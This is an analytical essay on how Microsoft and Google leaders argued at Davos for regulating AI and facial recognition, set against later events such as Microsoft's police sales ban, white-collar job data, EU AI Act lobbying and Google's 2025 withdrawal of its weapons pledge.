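At Davos in January 2019, Nadella said he could think of ten uses of facial recognition that would improve life and ten that would cause problems. Parker, in *Privacy is a human right, we need a GDPR for the world*, quotes him as saying that the market did not discriminate between the right use and the wrong one. He therefore welcomed "any regulation that helps the marketplace not be a race to the bottom". Microsoft was writing its own principles, but he said in Business Standard's *Need principles that can govern Artificial Intelligence,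 says Satya Nadella* (2019) that "self regulation only goes so far".

Smith had set out the reasoning seven weeks earlier in a Washington talk, the Brookings Institution's *Facial Recognition* (2018). An invented example illustrates it. Two firms sell equally good facial recognition, and a government offers a $10 million contract for it to track its critics. If both firms bid, each has an even chance of winning.

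| | The rival refuses | The rival bids |
|---|---|---|
| **The firm refuses** | $0, and nobody follows the critics | $0, and the rival's system follows them |
| **The firm bids** | $10 million | $5 million on average |

A firm earns more by bidding, whatever its rival does. If the rival is going to bid, refusing doesn't protect the critics either. A firm with scruples may still refuse, and Smith said Microsoft had turned down deals because it feared for people's rights. But a firm that refuses loses the money to a competitor with fewer scruples, and after enough such contracts the market may "tip" towards that competitor. A law that forbids both firms from making the sale, which Smith called a regulatory floor, removes the problem because neither can lose the contract to the other.

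The argument is sound only if the buyer can turn to another supplier. If only one firm had a system that worked, its refusal to sell would be enough and no law would be needed. Smith's figures suggest that buyers did have a choice, since 45 companies had submitted algorithms to the latest US government test.

It also doesn't cover Ito's example. Buyers normally want a system that recognises everyone, so competition should push firms to fix that fault if buyers can see it. Smith therefore proposed a different remedy for bias, laws that would require companies to document what their systems can't do and let outsiders test them. Markets are less able to correct surveillance, because the people being filmed aren't the customers.

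A sceptic would say that Microsoft wanted a legal minimum it already met. Smith answered the opposite suspicion, that only companies that are behind ask for regulation, by saying that Microsoft's algorithms were at or near the top of the test. That does little to answer the sceptic, because a leading company can afford compliance more easily than a small rival. The details give the sceptic only partial support. Microsoft's *Facial recognition*, the written version of the proposal, would require police to get a court order before tracking a particular person in public, except in emergencies, which is a real restriction on a possible customer. But it would let shops treat walking past a clear notice as consent. Microsoft acknowledged that consumer groups would want more than this and that European law already went further.

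### From data dignity to "inevitable"

Nadella next asked for "global norms", which is unsurprising because a floor in one country leaves firms elsewhere free to sell. He made the request in Davos in January 2020, where he also called for "data dignity", an idea that goes beyond privacy. In City AM's *Microsoft chief executive calls for ‘data dignity’ at Davos*, he said people's data has a value and asked why consumers should not benefit from it as advertisers do. He thought China cared as deeply about AI ethics as the United States did, and warned against splitting the internet or trade between them.

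He also said that regulation should apply more at "run-time" than at "design-time", that is, more to how people use a system than to how engineers build it. This approach suits facial recognition, since the same software can find a missing child or follow a dissident. But it is poorly suited to Russell's worry, because if the danger comes from the objective that engineers give a very capable system, waiting until somebody is using it may be too late.

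Smith was closer to Russell on timing, as both thought that waiting would make the job harder. Smith said that week that the world "should not wait for the technology to mature" before setting principles, ethics "and even rules" for AI. But Russell was asking for research, while Smith was asking for rules and had current products in mind.

In May 2022 Nadella told Schwab it was "inevitable to have stronger regulatory regimes around all facets of technology". This was a prediction, and weaker than his welcome for regulation in 2019. He was answering a question about data and consumer protection, and the laws he discussed were European ones on privacy and digital services. He said companies should anticipate such laws and adapt to them, and pointed out that Microsoft had extended the rights in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, to people worldwide. He wanted engineers to consider privacy,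 ethics and safety from the start, because faults are very hard to fix once billions of people use a product. He did not ask for a new law on AI, although he had just described a "copilot for every cognitive task" as within reach.

### What happened to office work

The Forum's forecast appears to have been wrong about when office jobs would disappear, at least in the United States. The main white-collar industries there grew steadily through the 2010s and began losing jobs only in late 2022, according to the Burning Glass Institute's *Axios Macro* (2026). The comparison is imperfect because the forecast covered occupations in 15 economies, and a growing bank can still employ fewer clerks. The pandemic also makes 2020 a poor year for checking employment forecasts.

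Since then, the job market has moved closer to what the employers expected. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports an estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs, or about 4.5%, than it would have had on its pre-pandemic trend. White-collar employment has fallen by some 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The shortfall comes mostly from reduced hiring rather than job losses. The researchers who made the estimate caution that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of it.

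Layoffs are a smaller issue so far. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 that companies have blamed on AI since May 2023, against 319,000 new construction jobs at data centres, though those jobs are little help to a graphic designer (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). Goldman's economists expect displacement to have a larger impact after 2027 (Cameron, 2026, *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt*).

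The best evidence that AI itself affects employment comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by 16% in relative terms, after controlling for firm-wide shocks. Employment of experienced workers in those occupations held steady. Companies used AI extensively both to automate work and to augment it, but the losses were concentrated where it automates work, so the distinction in IBM's first principle turned out to be useful.

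The evidence on shared gains is thinner and somewhat contradictory. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the asset manager Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations and found that real wage growth after 2023 was 6.7% lower in those that use AI most. They found no effect on employment or on top earners' pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found nearly the reverse, that companies adjusted jobs more than pay. The two groups measured exposure differently, and an average over all ages can hide a fall in employment among the young. On either account, though, many of the workers most exposed to AI are not getting the surplus. Nadella's 2017 worry looks justified, and there is still no new social contract.

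Moore's prediction about doctors has not come true. Goldman sees the damage to jobs in marketing, graphic design, customer service and technology, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*. The consultancy McKinsey expects healthcare to be among the main sources of new jobs over the next decade. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026) lists office and administrative support among the main losers, as the Forum's forecast did ten years earlier.

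### Microsoft and the police

On 11 June 2020, less than five months after Smith's remark in Davos, Microsoft announced that it would not sell facial recognition to US police departments until there was strong regulation "grounded in human rights". Microsoft's *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for Facial Recognition* (2022) extended restrictions beyond the police. From 21 June 2022, customers had to register and get approval before using the company's tools to identify or verify faces.

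In 2024 Microsoft added restrictions on police use to the terms for its Azure OpenAI Service, through which businesses use OpenAI's models. The 2025 code, which covers Microsoft's AI services more generally, bars facial recognition "by or for a state or local police department in the United States". For police in other countries, the ban covers only the use of live facial recognition on body-worn, dashboard or other mobile cameras to identify people in uncontrolled settings. The code also forbids all customers from tracking people continuously without their valid consent.

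So Microsoft gave up a whole class of customers even though no law made its competitors do the same. This is more than Nadella's argument would lead one to expect of a company, and it counts in favour of company principles. But his argument was also about what happens after a company refuses a customer, and a police department that Microsoft turns away can still try another supplier. Microsoft can also end its ban whenever it likes by updating the code.

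## The case for proportionate worldwide regulation

Like Nadella, Sundar Pichai wanted governments to limit facial recognition, but as part of a general framework for AI that would eventually cover every country. He had led Google since 2015 and became head of its parent company, Alphabet, in December 2019, a few weeks before he made the full case for this framework.

### The line about fire

Pichai had already made his best-known Davos remark at a town hall five days earlier. The broadcaster MSNBC and the technology site Recode hosted the event on Friday 19 January 2018, according to Morris (2018), in *Google CEO Has No Regrets About Firing Author of Anti-Diversity Memo*. Gizmodo (2018) places it in San Francisco and quotes him calling AI "more profound than, I dunno, electricity or fire". On 24 January he repeated the comparison to Schwab in Davos, without the "I dunno", and called AI "probably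 the most important thing humanity has ever worked on".

MSNBC planned to broadcast the town hall on 26 January, according to Android Authority's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai says artificial intelligence is like fire* (2018), so the Davos version may have reached many people first. According to a Bloomberg report on NDTV, Pichai had also used the line that week at "a pre-Davos forum", which could be a loose description of the San Francisco town hall or a separate occasion. He repeated it to Schwab on 22 January 2020. In April 2023, according to Fortune (2023), he told CBS that he had "always thought" of AI this way.

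Pichai's claim that AI was more profound than electricity can't be tested, but he concluded from it that AI was too important either to leave unregulated or to hold back.

### Demilitarising AI

In 2018 Pichai put more weight on the benefits. He told Schwab that many of the world's problems come from limited resources, and that AI might ease those limits, for example by helping to make clean energy cheap. He recalled that his family in India had waited five years for a telephone, which changed their lives. He also thought the risks were "important". According to 9to5Google's *Sundar Pichai on Google being a global, but local company* (2018), he wanted developers to think about safety "from day one", to be open about their progress and to work out global frameworks modelled on the Paris climate agreement.

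His most specific request was about weapons. CNN's *Google CEO* quotes him as saying that countries "have to agree to demilitarize AI". He argued that military AI would give no country a lasting advantage. NDTV quotes him calling AI "a great equaliser" and saying it would be hard to weaponise "because everyone will have the same ability to get you back". If rivals soon catch up and can retaliate, a country gives up little by agreeing not to use such weapons. Russell had made a similar appeal to self-interest on the 2016 panel about robots in war.

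But retaliation only deters an attacker if the other side has the weapons too. Pichai's argument therefore supports a stand-off between armed countries at least as well as it supports disarmament. It also assumes that AI spreads evenly and that victims know who attacked them. Even a temporary lead of a year or two could be long enough to win a war.

Google was working for the US military on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reports that thousands of employees signed a petition against the project in April 2018. A group of engineers also delayed a security feature that would have helped Google win military contracts, according to Bloomberg's *Google CEO thinks AI will be more a profound change than fire* (2020). Google decided not to renew the Maven contract.

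That June, Google published seven principles for AI and a list of applications it would not pursue, including weapons, other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people, and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". Google said it would continue to work with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, and search and rescue. The pledge was firmer than most company principles of the time, but it left Google to decide a technology's principal purpose.

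Theresa May, then the British prime minister, spoke in Davos the day after Pichai's 2018 interview. In *PM's speech at Davos 2018* (UK government, 2018), she also wanted shared international rules for AI, but her example was algorithms that perpetuate their developers' biases, and she did not discuss military AI. She said a new Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation would work with other countries and Britain would join the Forum's new AI council. She promised "innovation-friendly regulation" and concluded that the risks did not outweigh the opportunities, so the speech gave companies like Google little cause for concern.

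### Four days in January 2020

Pichai made his fullest case in an article, a speech and an interview within four days. The article, Pichai (2020), *Why Google thinks we need to regulate AI*, appeared in the Financial Times on 19 January. He wrote that companies could not simply build new technology and leave its use to market forces. He had "no question" that AI needed regulation, and the only question was how. His answer had four parts:

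- **Existing law where it fits.** The GDPR could be a foundation, and the rules for medical devices were a good starting point for AI-assisted heart monitors.
- **New rules for new areas.** Self-driving cars needed them, and governments should consider "all relevant costs and benefits" when writing them.
- **Proportion.** Regulators should weigh possible harms, above all in high-risk uses, against what society stands to gain.
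- **International alignment.** Global standards would work only if governments first agreed on core values.

On 20 January he repeated most of this at an event held by the think tank Bruegel in Brussels. He also said that Google Cloud was not selling general-purpose facial recognition while it worked out safeguards (Foo and Chalmers, 2020, *Google owner calls for 'proportionate approach' to AI regulation*). He thought companies like his should have a say in the rules, and said that "going it alone won't work for anyone" (The Jordan Times, 2020, *Google chief urges ‘proportionate’ AI regulation*).

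Two days later he told Schwab in Davos that the first efforts by the European Commission, the United States and the OECD were encouraging but had to become more specific. According to Verdict, he wanted developers to test AI for bias and safety and make sure it is accountable to people.

The request for alignment was less neutral than it sounds, because a compromise between Europe and the United States would have weakened Europe's rules. Foo and Chalmers report that the Commission was preparing a tougher approach than Washington, which had just published guidelines meant to limit regulators' overreach and had urged Europe not to be aggressive. Still, a company that sells in many countries has a legitimate reason to dislike following different rules in each.

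### Weighing harm against delay

Pichai's claim that "the biggest risk may be failing" to use AI to improve lives is closely tied to his idea of proportion. He made the claim in the article and again in Davos. *This is the biggest risk we face with AI* (Harris, 2020) quotes the reason he gave there, that AI "can impact on billions of people". The claim depends on AI providing benefits like one he cites, helping doctors find breast cancer.

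Suppose, with invented numbers, that a screening system will find 100 extra cancers a year if it works. If it has a hidden fault, it will miss 300 a year that doctors would have found. A regulator can allow it at once, or require a year of testing that is certain to reveal any fault. Over three years, assuming nobody notices the fault without the test, the expected number of extra cancers found is:

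| Chance of a hidden fault | Allow at once | Test for a year first |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 276 | 196 |
| 10% | 180 | 180 |
| 20% | 60 | 160 |

At 2%, the test costs more than it saves, and Pichai is right that caution can be the bigger risk, but at 20% he is wrong. Whether to require the test therefore depends on an estimate that is hard to make before testing. The company that built the system usually has the best information for that estimate, but it also has the most to gain from a low figure. How well proportionate regulation works thus depends on who weighs the risks and benefits, and Pichai was vague about who that should be.

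The example also leaves out harms that nobody can reverse. A delayed cure is a permanent loss to the patients who die waiting, but later patients still get it. If people lost control of a very capable system, as Russell feared, they might never regain it. Pichai's claim also concerned an unlikely danger, that the world would fail to work on AI. Google and its rivals were already spending heavily on it in 2020, so the realistic choice was between faster and slower progress.

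### Is AI like the climate?

Pichai told Schwab that "AI is no different from climate" because no country or group of countries can provide safety alone. He thought that sharing a climate had brought the world together in the Paris Agreement, and that AI would exert a similar "gravitational pull".

A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, so a country that cuts its emissions pays the full cost and gets only a small part of the benefit. Some AI risks are similar. A strict country can't easily keep out a fake video made in a lax one, and a system that escaped its developers' control could do harm anywhere. But a country that stops its police from tracking people with facial recognition protects its residents whatever its neighbours do. The same is true of rules for heart monitors and self-driving cars. For most of the examples Pichai gave that week, national law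 could provide much of the protection.

The Paris Agreement was also a modest model for regulating AI. It lets each country choose its own target and has no penalty for missing it. The United States had already given notice that it was leaving when Pichai praised the agreement. AI safety has no unit of measurement comparable to tonnes of emissions.

Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, described a different route in Davos on the same day. In her *Keynote speech by President von der Leyen at the World Economic Forum*, von der Leyen (2020) said that Europe had "set the pattern for the world" with the GDPR and must set "a similar frame" for AI, which foreign companies would have to follow if they wanted European customers. She planned a similar approach to the climate through a charge on carbon-intensive imports, though she preferred that other countries join in. A large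 market can thus act first and lead others to follow. Pichai did not ask Europe to wait, and he called the Commission's coming white paper on AI an important first step, but his slogan about climate made acting first sound more futile than it is.

### Rules on their own terms

Critics responded within days. Silicon Valley executives were embracing regulation "as long as the rules are written on their terms", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Google’s Sundar Pichai is the latest tech titan to embrace regulation* (2020). Others complained that Pichai was short on specifics, and the newspaper pointed out that a company has a financial motive to see its rivals bound by the same rules. Technology executives were also accused of changing the subject. Two years earlier, they had come to Davos to atone for misinformation, tax avoidance and antitrust violations. Now their message was that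 "it is not us you need to worry about", as South China Morning Post's *Tech CEOs in Davos dodge issues by warning audiences about AI* summarized it.

Google had reason to change the subject, because it was contesting billions of euros in EU antitrust fines and faced a US inquiry into its collection of health data, as Drozdiak (2020) recounts in *‘A.I. needs to be regulated’*. The two harms Pichai discussed most, deepfakes and the misuse of facial recognition, were also largely things that people outside Google might do with AI.

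Still, those harms were real. The same week, newspapers were reporting that a small start-up was supplying 600 law enforcement agencies with a tool for identifying strangers from their online photos. Google could have built such a tool but had declined to. Pichai also accepted binding law, and he chose as its foundation the GDPR, which constrained Google's own business. If he had only wanted to avoid regulation, he could have asked for voluntary standards. The charge of vagueness is harder to answer, because supporters of almost any rule can call it proportionate.

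### What the companies asked for in Brussels

Google gave more detail in May 2020 in a 45-page response to the Commission's white paper. Google's *Responding to the European Commission’s AI white paper* links the response to Pichai's January visit. Google recommended relying on existing laws and filling any gaps with "practical, principles-based rules", according to Insurance Journal's *Google Urges EU to Use Current Laws, Not New Ones* (2020). Business Insider reported that Google praised the Commission's risk-based approach but wanted a "more carefully nuanced definition" of high-risk uses. That definition decides who has obligations under a risk-based law, so narrowing it would reduce the law's scope. Google's recommendations did not contradict Pichai's earlier public statements.

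The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021. The main dispute was over general-purpose AI models, which other companies can adapt to many uses. Google and Microsoft wanted the obligations to fall only on those who deployed such models in "risky" ways, according to FAUN.dev's *Report details how Big Tech is leaning on EU not to regulate*. Its source is Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that wants stricter rules and published its findings in *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023). The group obtained documents showing that technology companies, particularly American ones, also tried to reduce the requirements for high-risk systems.

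The companies' argument was reasonable, because a developer can't know that some customer will use its model to sort job applicants, while the customer does. But the customer can't inspect the training data or retrain the model, so if the model is biased, only the developer can fix it properly. Pichai's proposal to tailor rules to each sector left a gap here, because a general-purpose model belongs to no sector until someone uses it.

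Social Europe makes the harsher accusation that companies called for regulation in public but "fiercely resisted" any regulation of general-purpose models in private. It reports that industry accounted for 86% of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023, a figure that measures access but not what companies said in the meetings. Pichai had never promised to support rules for general-purpose models, so the better complaint against him is that his public position was broad enough to be consistent with almost any lobbying.

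By February 2023 the lobbying seemed to be working, because the Parliament and the member states had both put off the question of general-purpose models. But lawmakers included these models in the final Act, so Google and Microsoft lost on the point that mattered most to them. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate the models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month.

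If their critics are right, they and other companies have had more success in influencing the details. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* reports that early in 2025 Google cast doubt on whether it would join the voluntary code that spells out the Act's requirements for general-purpose models. Google signed the final version that summer. The Commission has since planned to reopen the Act itself. In January 2026, two campaign groups alleged that this plan was largely the result of industry lobbying, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre.

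### The end of the weapons pledge

On 4 February 2025 Google removed its promises on weapons and surveillance, according to Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). The company's announcement, *Responsible AI*, doesn't mention the promises. Google explained the change partly by "a global competition" for leadership in AI, which it thought democracies should win. It would now judge specific work by whether the benefits "substantially outweigh potential risks". This replaced a flat ban with the kind of weighing that Pichai had recommended to governments. Google's new position also differed greatly from his 2018 view that military AI offered no lasting advantage and his 2020 view that countries would converge.

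That July, Google was one of four companies to sign Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each for AI prototypes, with uses including "warfighting", according to Biddle (2026) in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. In April 2026 it agreed to classified military use of its AI, as Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) confirmed. The terms allow "any lawful purpose" but state that the technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Experts told Nolan (2026), for *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, that the Pentagon has no enforceable duty to respect those limits.

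About a thousand employees signed a protest letter, but this time Google did not give way. Turner writes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that Demis Hassabis insisted the principles "haven't changed". *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind, resigned in October over the military contracts.

All this makes Google's principles less credible, but it supports Pichai's argument that principles aren't enough. Nolan reports that Anthropic was the one leading AI company to refuse the "any lawful purpose" terms, and that the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk and ordered contractors to stop using its products. A company is unlikely to keep a promise for long under pressure from a customer that powerful. European law doesn't solve this problem, because the AI Act exempts systems used only for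 military, defence or national security purposes.

### Early days in 2021

Pichai used the Paris comparison again at the Forum's online meeting on 28 January 2021, this time for quantum computing as well as AI. He also defended Google over a dispute with Timnit Gebru, a researcher known for work on racial bias in facial recognition, who had left in December. She said Google fired her after demanding that she retract a paper, while Google said she resigned. Nearly 2,700 employees signed a petition supporting her. Although the dispute was about withdrawing a paper, Pichai said the arguments at Google seemed intense because it was more transparent than most companies, according to Bloomberg's *Google CEO says internal rancor over AI due to transparency* (2021).

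When asked whether AI could help distribute vaccines, Pichai said that "these are still the early days of AI" and that it would reach its real potential in 10 to 20 years, the Deccan Herald reported. Business Today's summary gave a slightly shorter wait. He admitted that AI had not played a significant role in the pandemic, though he expected it to do more in future ones. That timetable would justify regulating heart monitors and cars first and general-purpose systems later. But Google was already using large language models, the subject of Gebru's paper, in its search engine, and OpenAI released a chatbot built on one 22 months after Pichai spoke.
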